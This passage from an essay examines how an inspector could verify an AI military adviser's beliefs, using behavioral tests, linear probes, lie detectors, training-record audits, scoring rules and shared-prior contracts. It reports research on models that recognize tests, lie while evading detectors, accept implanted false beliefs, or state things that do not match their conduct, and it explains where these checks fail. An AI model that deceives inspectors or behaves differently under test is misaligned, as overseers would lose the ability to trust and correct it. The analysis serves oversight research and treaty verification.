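The theorem recovers the true probabilities if the agent is competent in the real environment. An inspector who suspects a skewed prior wants the adviser's own probabilities, which may be false. Suppose the true chance of attack is 2% but the adviser believes it is 8%. Asked about 15 crises, it picks "at least one attack", which it believes has a 71% chance but really has a 26% chance. That is 65% below the best possible performance, so the adviser is not competent in the theorem's sense and the guarantee doesn't apply.

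In a variant for this purpose, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is nearly optimal by its own world model. The same algorithm then returns that model, with the same error bound. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone cannot establish this kind of assumption about the planner. The adviser that picked "at least one attack" might instead believe the correct 2% and have a planner that exaggerates how fast small risks add up.

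Lu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about transitions that fail their filter. They show that when an agent performs poorly under the true probabilities, a different world model can make the same behavior count as competent, so behavior does not determine the agent's world model for those transitions. They make no claim about these uncertified transitions, because poor performance might come from bad planning or a wrong model.

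Even with a perfect planner, uncertainty about the rate of attack causes another error, because the binomial formula treats p as fixed. Suppose the adviser's 8% comes from a weak Beta prior with a strength of 5. Each quiet crisis would lower the adviser's estimate for the next one, so it would put the chance of no attacks in 15 crises at 55%. The adviser would pick "no attacks", and the inspector would wrongly conclude that its estimate was below 5%. The inspector could detect the mistake by offering a bet on the next crisis alone.

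### What an inspector could check

The method requires a system that adopts the goals it is given, and the evidence that language models do this is mixed. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 kinds of question about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They then tried to predict some of a model's answers from others, using a single number per case to represent its belief. This worked well for the most capable models, even for ways of posing the decision that they had not used to fit the method. Weaker models were less consistent. However, *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Yamin and co-authors that models tend to revert to their own preferences when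 a user specifies others. The two findings are compatible because a model's choices can closely follow one belief while its threshold for acting differs from the assigned one.

For the crisis adviser, such a drift would make its estimate of the chance of attack look lower than it is. The test asks an adviser built to minimize deaths to consider pursuing a goal that requires attacks. Suppose the adviser still gives some weight to minimizing deaths, so it picks "no attacks in 15 crises" unless the alternative is at least twice as likely. An adviser that put the chance of attack in each crisis at 7% would then be mistaken for one that put it below 5%.

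An inspector could look for this by asking the adviser about simulated attacks whose frequency the inspector has set. The inspector could also pose one decision in several forms, as Smolin and Wilder did. For example, the inspector could tell the adviser to act if the probability of an attack is above 5%, to treat a missed attack as 19 times worse than a false alarm, or to decide whether to bet on an attack at odds of 19 to 1. These forms are equivalent, so an adviser that acts on one belief and adopts the goals it is given should answer all three the same way.

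*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a way to test stated probabilities against past cases. If a stated probability is the belief behind an agent's choices, then among cases with the same stated probability, the choices should not help predict what happened. Suppose the adviser gave a 5% chance of attack in a hundred different weeks, and attacks followed more often in the weeks when it also advised raising the alert. Unless the alerts provoked the attacks, the adviser was acting on something that the 5% left out. The test needs many cases, so it works for border incidents and missile tests but not for wars.

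The inspector can measure competence for the same common events. Some newer work assumes less competence. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents must contain a partial world model if their basic actions, such as picking up a block, work as intended in most tasks of a given kind. A military adviser's partial model might cover moving ships and reading radar but not a first strike, which nobody has seen the adviser carry out.

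Some of the theorem's conditions are plainly false in real crises. It requires that the probabilities never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other, but a war can permanently change the rival's intentions or destroy one of the governments. The adviser would have to accept these conditions as part of the exercise. Even a complete table of transition probabilities would not determine what the adviser would do after an outside change to the environment, as the two models of one clinic showed. If a rival's radio silence always begins in the same week as a missile alert, the table is the same whichever causes the other, but the adviser's reaction to jammed radios may depend on which it thinks is the cause.

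Checking choices alone cannot establish that the system behaves the same way under test as it does in use. The questions make this problem worse, because a system that can recognize a test would recognize this one from the first question. No commander would ask an adviser to press one of two buttons depending on how many of the next 25 crises end in an attack.

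## Reading beliefs from a system's internals and training records

An inspector who worries that the adviser will recognize a test can ask to look inside it instead. How much this helps depends on the level of access. An inspector who has access only to inputs and outputs can run the adviser in any situation and record its recommendation. Access to the full algorithm also lets the inspector follow every step of the computation, but the parts are unlabeled, like a program whose variable names have been replaced with random strings. A labeled algorithm also shows which parts are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions.

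### Weights without labels

An inspector who is given a network's weights has the full algorithm but isn't told what its numbers represent. Suppose the adviser were one line of code that recommends a strike whenever A × B is greater than C, with A = 0.08, B = 10,000 and C = 500. A could be the chance of attack and B the deaths an attack would cause. Alternatively, the adviser could be certain of an attack and count each of its 10,000 victims as 0.08 of a person. In the first case, the adviser has a belief that the inspector may dispute, while in the second its objective breaks a promise to count every death equally. The inspector can see every number and predict every recommendation without knowing which interpretation is right.

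An analyst can also choose where to draw the boundaries between the parts. They could call nearly the whole program the action selector and treat "beliefs" and "preferences" as parts that only pass information to it. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent pair, and preferring simpler labelings again doesn't rule it out, because a labeling with fewer boundaries is shorter to describe.

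Assumptions about how beliefs behave can narrow the choice. For example, beliefs should respond to evidence much faster than preferences do, so if A fell after several quiet weeks, the inspector would have a reason to call it a belief. This test works badly for beliefs that change slowly. With a prior of strength 1,000, one quiet week lowers an estimate of 8% only to 7.992%, so the estimate looks about as fixed as a preference.

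One objection to labeling part of a system as its preferences is that no such part may exist. Preferences might instead be a function that an observer computes from many of the system's parameters to make sense of it. One reply is that every description of a system's parts is some observer's description, and that this one is justified if it predicts how the system will change its plans when it learns something new. That seems right for someone who only wants predictions. But two rivals could compute different functions from the same weights and so disagree about the adviser's preferences, even if neither had misread the code. The same could happen with its beliefs.

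### What would count as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating something inside a language model as a belief. All four are matters of degree.

*Accuracy* requires that the reading be mostly right on subjects where the model should know the truth, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. *Coherence* requires that readings be logically consistent and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. If the model believes that Paris is in France, for example, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France. *Uniformity* requires that one method of reading work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. *Use* requires that the model rely on the representation to produce its output. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If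 researchers edit its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, they have some evidence that it uses the representation.

No single criterion for a belief reading, such as accuracy, coherence or use by the model, is enough. A reading could be accurate on every test sentence because it tracks what is easy to verify online, or coherent because it tracks what most Westerners believe. Use is the hardest to check, because nobody understands a language model's overall procedure well enough to know what role its beliefs should play.

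Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, so Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims about future world events. That rules out claims about the chance of an attack, so the inspector would have to develop the method on questions about cities and arithmetic, then hope it also works on a rival's intentions.

### Linear probes

The most common method is to train a linear probe on a model's activations, which are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. Researchers feed the model many sentences that they know to be true or false and record the activations h at the last token of each sentence. They then look for weights w that make

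σ(w · (h − μ))

close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones. Here μ is the average activation, and the function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights define a "truth direction", and the probe scores a new sentence by how far its activations lie along it.

Early truth probes handled negation poorly. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts, and accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found part of the explanation in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onward. But from layers 4 to 10 it classified almost all negated sentences backwards, and it handled them well only in the middle layers.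 The early-layer probes had apparently learned something about the form of the sentence as well as its truth.

Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions appear in later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts, that probes generalize worse when problems need more steps, and that telling the model to judge correctness changes the direction. An inspector's choice of layer, training sentences and prompt can therefore affect the result. A system has to work out the chance of an attack from many facts, so the results on multi-step problems are probably a better guide to reading that estimate than the results on simple facts.

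Researchers disagree about whether models represent truth in the same way across tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task generally fail on others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that in more capable models, probes trained on simple statements also work on logical combinations of them and on question answering. Both could be right if truth directions, the patterns in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones, become more uniform as models improve, but neither paper tested a model near today's frontier. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* also doesn't establish whether models use these directions.

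*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examines whether a probe can distinguish a model that is playing a role from one whose beliefs have changed. The models played historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play a role changed what it said but had little effect on the probe's readings. The effects of further training varied, as the table shows. On the table's scale, 0 is the average reading for false sentences and 1 is the average for true ones.

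| Further training | Rise in the reading for relevant false claims | False claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Fuller training in a character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that makes a model misbehave broadly | 0.28 | 56% |

The model with the fuller character training defended false claims at least as often as the misbehaving model, although its probe readings moved less than half as far. An inspector who used only the probe would rank the two models differently from one who only argued with them. Sturgeon and colleagues add that probes may track coherence, or how likely a sentence is to appear in text, instead of belief.

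### Whether the readings predict action

A reading that satisfied the other criteria would still be of little value to the inspector if the adviser acted on something else. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested this in a text maze where the model gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to read the model's beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and they inferred the value it placed on each state from its moves. Their *belief-action gap* is

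R = maxₐ′ E[g(result of a′)] − E[g(result of a)],

where a is the action the model took, g is the inferred value, and E is the average over the states the model might be in, according to the probes. R is zero when the model takes the best action given those beliefs and values.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the model's actions and its measured beliefs was 0.467 when it had to act immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. However, the probes' readings became less precise after reasoning. On states not seen in training, their top prediction of the location was right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. In three examples of failure, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen path but walked into it anyway.

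Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's actions. Replacing its written reasoning with reasoning from another decision redirected the action, but editing its activations gave only limited control. Information that a probe can read easily may therefore have little influence on the model's choice.

The size of the gap between belief and action is less certain than its existence, because calculating it requires the model's values, which had to be inferred. The inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap is probably error in these values. Even in a small maze, researchers who can read every activation still have to separate beliefs from goals.

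Other results are more encouraging. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how strongly a model represents two competing beliefs with the scores it gives to the matching actions. On one task the correlation was about 0.7 for a Llama model and 0.4 for a Gemma model, so belief strength accounted for about half of the variation in the Llama model's action scores and less than a fifth in the Gemma model's.

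Asking a model directly what it believes works surprisingly well. For the most capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the model's other answers combined. Every model failed the stricter test from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* on four medical diagnosis tasks, but the stronger models' stated probabilities left out little of what their choices revealed. Adding a model's choice to its stated probability improved predictions of the true diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

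These models had no obvious reason to misreport a diagnosis. According to the same paper, its tests could not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent. Mythos 5's answers about harm were often sound but did not match its conduct.

The belief an inspector measures may also belong to one run of a model rather than to the model in general. Smolin and Wilder had two models start reasoning about a case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each start. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the starts. Two copies of the crisis adviser with the same weights and intelligence reports might therefore settle on 4% and 7%, and only one would recommend a strike. An inspector who studied the weights could at best learn the distribution of such estimates.

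### A falsehood alarm that stayed quiet

Decoding methods turn activations into words, so they can reveal things the inspector did not think to look for. A *logit lens* passes activations from a middle layer directly to the model's final output step to see which words they favor. A *Jacobian lens* first applies a fitted linear map that approximates how those activations affect the last layer. Newer tools, including activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, produce free-form descriptions.

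All of these outputs need interpretation. If the word "false" appears, the model may be treating a claim as false, or it may only be processing a text about falsehood. A free-form description comes from another trained model, which can be wrong.

The method that Slocum and colleagues tested requires a new training run for each set of false beliefs, which is expensive for researchers who want to see how a model behaves under many of them. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead tried to train one model, based on Qwen3-8B, to believe whatever fact appeared in a marked part of its prompt. They trained it on documents covering thousands of invented facts and used a Jacobian lens to flag falsehoods.

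The researchers measured a *belief rate*, the share of responses in which the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts not seen in training, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. These new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rate was lower on false facts from public datasets. The model also abandoned its beliefs under pressure more often than models trained separately on each fact.

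To measure the alarm, Sutradhar and Roger counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers. When they gave the original model a false fact, the count rose well above its normal level. In the trained model, a false fact in the marked part of the prompt produced no more of these words than a true one.

Models trained on one false fact still registered other false facts as false, which makes it less likely that training simply stopped the lens from working. But the main model's count was also lower than the original model's for false statements outside the marked part of the prompt, so training may have weakened the signal for falsehood more generally.

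The researchers then added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming its source anywhere, including in its reasoning. The belief rate rose again. But the reward was almost the same as the measure, so the model might have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more deeply. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that optimizing against the measure made it harder to trust. They had not trained against the lens, so it could still provide a separate check.

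Likewise, a good score on an inspection is weak evidence if the owner has trained the system on something close to the inspector's measure, even for innocent reasons. The inspector would need to know what the owner trained against, or use some measures the owner had not seen.

### A lie and a sincere error

If the quiet alarm is accurate, the trained model had no doubt to hide. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, distinguishes honesty, which depends on whether a model's statement matches its belief, from accuracy, which depends on whether its belief matches the truth. Suppose someone asks the adviser whether the rival once attacked a neighbor that had just stood down, and the rival never did.

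| Adviser states | Adviser believes | Would a perfect lie detector respond? | Is the belief true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It did not attack | It did not attack | No | Yes |
| It attacked | It did not attack | Yes | Yes |
| It did not attack | It attacked | Yes | No |
| It attacked | It attacked | No | No |

The last row matters most to the inspector. The adviser has a false belief about the rival that may lead it to recommend a strike, but a lie detector would not catch this because the adviser is saying what it believes.

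Researchers testing lie detectors often exclude questions that the model gets wrong. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) excludes them because it tests whether detectors can recover knowledge that a model has but contradicts. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, do the same when they prompt models to lie. This makes sense for testing lie detectors, but the resulting scores don't show how well anyone can find a model's false beliefs.

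Detection results are mixed even for lies. Cooney's team tested three detectors based on activations or output probabilities. When models were instructed to lie, the detectors' median accuracies ranged from 0.81 to 0.85 (chance is 0.5). After the team trained the same models to lie, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A judge that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning showed the hidden belief. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results on most of these models with newer probes, but they note that probes "can only be as accurate as the model's own belief".

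Cooney and colleagues also describe a circularity. To know that a model is lying, researchers must already know what it believes. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex.

The inspector therefore has to compare the adviser's beliefs with the facts as well as with its statements. For example, they could consult historical records to check whether the supposed attack on a neighbor happened.

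### Training records

Training records offer indirect evidence of where a belief came from. Herrmann and Levinstein note that whoever controls a model's training data and prompts could in principle give it grossly false beliefs. If the adviser is certain about an attack that never happened, and the inspector finds that the owner generated thousands of documents about it last year, the owner is fairly clearly the source. If the claim instead appears in old newspapers in the training data, the owner may never have noticed it.

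Training records show what text a model was trained on, but not what it came to believe. A model that claims the sky is green has the same training record whether it is lying, sincere or repeating a reflex. Training can also change beliefs about subjects it doesn't mention. In experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues, training that made models misbehave broadly raised the truth readings most for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible. Someone searching the training data for such statements might find none.

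A system can acquire some beliefs after training. The model that Sutradhar and Roger built takes its false fact from the prompt, so an inspector could learn from its training records that it generally tends to accept such facts, but not which one it will receive. A crisis adviser also gets daily intelligence reports. The inspector would therefore need the system's instructions and data feeds as well as its training data.

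The inspector also has to establish that the records are genuine and complete. The owner could register a cryptographic fingerprint of the training data before training starts. This would expose later changes to the file, but it would not show that the owner trained on that file, or only on that file. A stronger check is to rerun parts of the training, because a network's starting weights, its training code, and the data and its order almost completely determine the result. If the owner saves the weights at regular intervals, the inspector can start from one saved version, rerun the training on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next saved version. The draft treaty on superintelligence provides for rerunning declared workloads in this way.

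The inspector must accept an approximate match because numerical results differ slightly between runs. Rerunning everything would take as much compute as the original training, so the inspector would have to sample. Suppose the run has 10,000 segments and the inspector reruns 100 at random. If the records are false for 300 segments, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If they are false for only one segment, the chance is 1%.

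The relevant text can be a tiny share of the training data. When Sutradhar and Roger trained models on single false facts for comparison, they used 10,000 documents for each fact. At about 300 words a document, that is three million words, or less than one part in three million of a ten-trillion-word corpus. The inspector could rerun the final stages of training in full, since they are usually much shorter than the initial stage, but would still have to sample the rest.

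Even a perfect match shows only that training on the declared data produces the declared weights. The inspector must also confirm that the owner did no further training afterward and that the adviser in use has those weights. Confirming this depends on the largely unproven checks on chips and networks that Baker's team described. Someone would still have to search trillions of words for false claims.

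### What disclosure would cost

Daley's warning that more assurance can expose more secrets applies especially to beliefs. A rival learns nothing about the owner's spies from the objective "minimize expected deaths." But an 8% estimate may rest on intercepted messages or a source in the rival's defense ministry, and changes in the estimate can reveal more than its level. Suppose the adviser's estimate jumps from 2% to 29% whenever the lights come on in a certain bunker. The rival learns that the owner can see the bunker, and that the adviser assigns the lights a probability 20 times as high before an attack as at other times, so it can keep the bunker dark in future.

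A rival that knows both the estimate and the 5% threshold can also work out how far it can go before the adviser recommends a strike. This could prevent an accidental war if the rival stays well clear of the threshold, but it could also encourage the rival to push right up to it. Training records may include classified reports, and an inspector who could copy the weights would have a complete copy of the adviser.

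The two sides could limit these losses by running agreed questions in a sealed facility and releasing only the answers. For example, the inspector might learn whether the estimate is below 5% but not its exact value. Each yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, but twenty answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, and five were enough to locate the switch in the test with 25 crises. The owner would therefore want to limit the number of questions and their subjects.

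Alternatively, the owner could let the inspector examine the adviser before loading any secret intelligence, and the inspector could ask what it concludes from evidence both sides already have. This would test much of the prior and the world model while protecting current sources. It seems the most acceptable arrangement for a wary state, but it would not test the estimate that would determine the recommendation in a crisis.

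A rival that inspects the adviser's beliefs and knows it plans no attack may still be unable to prove that the 8% estimate is too high without revealing its own war plans. It also has little reason to report every error it finds. If the adviser's world model omits the rival's newest submarines, the rival learns that its secret is safe and may prefer not to correct the mistake.

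## When is a belief skewed? Standards for rivals who disagree

Suppose the inspector has correctly read the adviser's estimate of an 8% chance of attack but thinks the right figure is 2%. Honest analysts could hold either number, so the gap doesn't show that anyone tampered with the adviser. To object, the inspector needs a standard that the owner could accept before either side knows whom it will favor.

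### Scoring past forecasts

The obvious standard is accuracy. A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and the actual outcome into a number. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) dates the principled use of such rules in meteorology, economics and psychology to the 1970s.

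Some natural rules are not proper. Count an attack as 1 and no attack as 0, and let the penalty be the gap between forecast and outcome. Someone who believes 8% and reports r then expects a penalty of

0.08(1 − r) + 0.92r = 0.08 + 0.84r,

which is smallest when r is zero. The rule rewards this forecaster for denying a risk that they believe in. Squaring the gap fixes the problem, because 0.08(1 − r)² + 0.92r² is smallest at r = 0.08.

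Another strictly proper rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under this rule, the expected cost of a wrong forecast is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as *Proper Scoring Rules* explains. This is another name for the relative entropy that measured the risk-averse planner's departure from its original probabilities. If the true chance of attack is 2%, a 2% forecaster gains on an 8% forecaster by an average of

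0.02 × log(0.02/0.08) + 0.98 × log(0.98/0.92) ≈ 0.0342

per case. The total lead is the logarithm of the odds for someone who began with no opinion about which forecaster was right. Odds of 20 to 1 need a lead of log 20, or about 3.0, and reaching it takes about 88 independent cases on average. If 8% is the true chance, about 57 cases are enough.

Each quiet case multiplies the odds in favor of 2% by only 1.065, so it takes 48 in a row to reach 20 to 1. A single attack divides the odds by 4, which cancels about 22 quiet cases.

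Two rivals that had a serious crisis every other year would need 176 years to collect 88 cases. Weekly forecasts accumulate faster, but fifty weeks of one standoff are not fifty independent cases. The inspector's own side also controls the outcomes, because the forecasts are about whether it will attack. It can make the 2% forecast look good by not attacking for as long as it likes. For frequent events such as missile tests, though, an owner whose adviser kept forecasting 8% for things that happened 2% of the time would struggle to defend the gap as a difference of opinion.

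### Giving the adviser the inspector's beliefs

Without a long record, the inspector can use the substitution test to check whether the disagreement matters. The inspector runs the adviser's objective and planner with the inspector's own beliefs and sees whether the recommendation changes. The table applies this test to the original crisis, where holding back risks 10,000 deaths and a strike causes 500.

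| Adviser's chance of attack | Inspector's chance of attack | Adviser recommends | With the inspector's figure | Extra expected deaths, by the inspector's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | Strike first | Hold back | 300 |
| 6% | 4% | Strike first | Hold back | 100 |
| 4% | 0.5% | Hold back | Hold back | 0 |
| 40% | 8% | Strike first | Strike first | 0 |

The advice depends only on which side of the 5% threshold a belief falls. A gap of two percentage points changes the advice in the second row, but an eightfold disagreement in the third row does not. The last column shows the loss the inspector would expect from acting on the adviser's belief, which helps in deciding which objections are worth raising.

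The threshold depends on the stakes, so the inspector would have to repeat the test over a varied list of crises. If a strike would kill 100 people instead of 500, for example, the threshold falls to 1%. The adviser in the third row would then recommend a strike at its own estimate of 4% but not at the inspector's 0.5%.

An unchanged recommendation can also hide a problem with the planner. The risk-averse planner recommended a strike even at 2%, so replacing its 8% with the inspector's 2% would change nothing. The inspector should not conclude that the system is sound, since the planner is producing the strike recommendation.

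As with any assumed probability, someone must verify that the adviser uses the inspector's figure, and the inspector may have to reveal some of its own plans. The test also cannot show which side is mistaken, so an inspector that always entered a 0% chance of attack could object to every recommendation to strike.

### A prior that both sides accept

The two sides could instead agree on a prior before any crisis begins. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people share a prior and their updated probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. *Common knowledge* means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. So if two people who update by Bayes' rule keep telling each other 8% and 2%, they must have started from different priors.

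If both sides had agreed on a common prior of 2%, an adviser at 8% would need evidence 4.26 times as likely to appear before an attack as at other times. The inspector could ask what that evidence was, and the owner might show it to a neutral examiner. The two sides would also have to agree on how likely each kind of evidence is with and without an attack coming, because a full prior includes those probabilities too.

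Someone has to choose the numbers, because history doesn't determine them. One historian might count 100 past alerts and find that attacks followed 2 of them. Another might count only alerts between states that had already fought a war, and find 8 in 100. Both choices are defensible, and each government would know which one suited it. A partial remedy is to apply the same prior to both sides' systems. A state that argued for a high prior so that its own adviser could recommend a strike would then give its rival's adviser the same freedom.

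A treaty body that averages two governments' estimates can lose what it could have learned from them about each side's private evidence. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) contains an example. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, see only their own, and put it back. Suppose 5% of the balls are white. Each person then says how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. Someone who drew a white ball knows the number is even only if the other person also drew one, and so says 5%. If both say 5%, the average is 5%, but anyone who hears both answers can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. The two people would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers, but rival intelligence services seldom explain their figures to each other.

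### A contract that lets the beliefs compete

Rivals who cannot agree on a prior might still agree on how much weight to give each side's beliefs as events unfold. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties, possibly two nations, who build one machine to act for both. They have different utility functions, U₁ and U₂, and different beliefs. A policy for the machine is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy is better for both parties, each judging by its own beliefs.

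Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy must choose actions to maximize

w₁ P₁(o) E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ P₂(o) E₂[U₂ | o]

for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. Here o is everything the machine has observed so far, P₁(o) is the probability that the first party's beliefs gave to those observations (given the machine's actions), and E₁ is an average under that party's beliefs. The machine uses each party's own beliefs to judge what is good for that party. It also gives more weight, over time, to the interests of whichever party predicted the observations better.

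The proof treats the machine as a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. With probability w₁, the first party's beliefs are right and the agent should maximize U₁, and with probability w₂, the second party's beliefs are right and it should maximize U₂. The agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which produces the factors P₁(o) and P₂(o).

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from sharing. With equal starting weights, Critch's formula produces this policy. After the robot sees red, giving Alice the whole cake scores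 0.9 × 30 = 27, sharing scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3.

A robot with a fixed weighted objective cannot do this. Regardless of the color it sees, it gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds, gives it to Bob if her weight is below one third, and shares it between them otherwise. Critch shows that every such policy, including any way of breaking ties at the two boundaries, is worse than the bet for at least one of them. Fixed weights are efficient when the parties have the same beliefs, because P₁(o) and P₂(o) are then equal and cancel out.

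Suppose two rivals jointly owned a crisis adviser, with equal starting weights. The first put the chance of attack in a crisis at 8%, and the second put it at 2%. After ten quiet crises, the first rival's weight would be about 35% and the second's about 65%. If the first crisis brought an attack instead, the weights would be 80% and 20%. These shifts come from the same ratios as the scoring calculation, but nobody has to wait for 88 cases or declare either belief skewed.

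If the weight a machine gives each side's interests depends on what it has seen, a declaration like "both nations' interests count equally" would be true only at the start. An accurate declaration would have to include both sides' beliefs and the rule for shifting the weights.

Critch assumes that the parties have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and still disagree, and calls this assumption critical. The result doesn't determine the starting weights, and a policy that serves one party alone counts as Pareto optimal. Critch also leaves open how to make the parties report their beliefs honestly and how to ensure that both do better than they would without a deal. Rivals face a further difficulty because one party controls the event both are predicting. A state that forecast 2% and then stayed quiet through 48 crises would hold a 20-to-1 advantage in weight. If it then attacked, its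 advantage would fall only to 5 to 1.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to sharing only because their predictions conflict. Whatever the true chance of red is, the bet gives out one whole cake, so their true expected utilities add up to 30. Sharing would give them a total of 40. At least one of them therefore has a true expected utility of 15 or less from the bet, although both expected 27.

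Mongin calls it *spurious unanimity* when people agree on what to do but disagree on the reasons. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-modernizing neighbor. One group expects the bridge to end the old way of life and welcomes that. The other group treasures the old way of life and expects the bridge only to make it a little more convenient. Mongin argues that an international organization should not cite their agreement to justify paying for the bridge, because their reasons contradict each other.

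This happens whenever two people disagree about which of two outcomes is better and disagree strongly enough about which event is more likely. One can then construct an action that each person expects to bring about the outcome they prefer. Mongin shows that in Savage's theory even a small difference in probabilities guarantees such cases. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

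One could defend Critch's contract by arguing that the parties consented to it. States make treaties without agreeing on their reasons, and Mongin separates whether a decision is legitimate from whether a shared preference shows that an option is better. That defense seems adequate for the contract, but it doesn't help an inspector who wants to treat agreement as evidence of shared beliefs.

Suppose the owner's adviser puts the chance of attack at 8% but counts deaths from its own strike double. It scores holding back at 800 and striking at 1,000, so it recommends holding back, which has the lower score. The inspector, who puts the chance at 2% and weights all deaths equally, scores the same options at 200 and 500 and also favors holding back. If the rival's new missiles raise the toll of an attack to 15,000, the adviser's scores become 1,200 and 1,000, and it recommends a strike. The inspector's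 scores become 300 and 500, which still favor holding back. The inspector could not have predicted this disagreement from the adviser's past recommendations, even if the two had agreed for years.

### What central banks disclose

Central banks have experience disclosing both their goals and the forecasts behind their decisions. Geraats (2000), in *Why Adopt Transparency?*, distinguishes five kinds of transparency. *Political* transparency covers objectives, such as an inflation target. *Economic* transparency covers data, models and forecasts, and *procedural* transparency covers strategy, minutes and votes. These three correspond roughly to an AI system's objective, beliefs and planner. The other two cover announcing decisions and carrying them out.

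In Geraats's model, the public doesn't know what inflation rate the bank really wants and tries to infer it from interest rates. If a bank with a 2% target cuts rates, the public can't tell whether it expects a slump or privately accepts higher inflation. A published forecast helps separate the two explanations. A cut fits the target if the bank expects inflation of 1%, but looks suspicious if it expects 3%. The forecast makes the interest rate a clearer signal of the bank's intentions, so the bank gains more by building a reputation for low inflation. The public generally needs forecasts of both inflation and output, because the bank adjusts the rate in response to shocks to both supply and demand.

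It also matters whether a forecast is conditional. A *conditional* forecast assumes a given interest rate, while an *unconditional* one includes the changes the bank plans to make. Geraats finds that publishing an unconditional inflation forecast can backfire, because the public infers the bank's intentions from the forecast and ignores its actions, so the bank loses its reason to build a reputation by acting. An inspector should likewise ask how likely an attack is if the adviser's side holds back. An adviser that planned to strike first could truthfully forecast almost no chance of an attack, because it expected the strike to prevent one.

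In some earlier models, publishing forecasts does harm, but according to Geraats the public in those models already knows the bank's preferences. An inspector who has verified a system's objective is closer to that situation, so forecasts are useful mainly for predicting what the system will do, and much less for working out its objective.

Geraats (2002), in *Central Bank Transparency*, separates the effects of reduced uncertainty from those of changed incentives, and there is some evidence for both. Geraats (2005), in *Transparency of Monetary Policy*, cites studies that link openness to more predictable decisions, lower average inflation and a lower cost of reducing inflation. These studies are suggestive at best about intentions, since they measure inflation and market reactions. Many banks also became more open while changing in other ways, such as gaining independence from governments.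 Eijffinger and Geraats (2006) built an index of all five kinds of openness for nine major central banks from 1998 to 2002. The average score rose significantly, mostly because the banks disclosed more economic information, such as forecasts and models.

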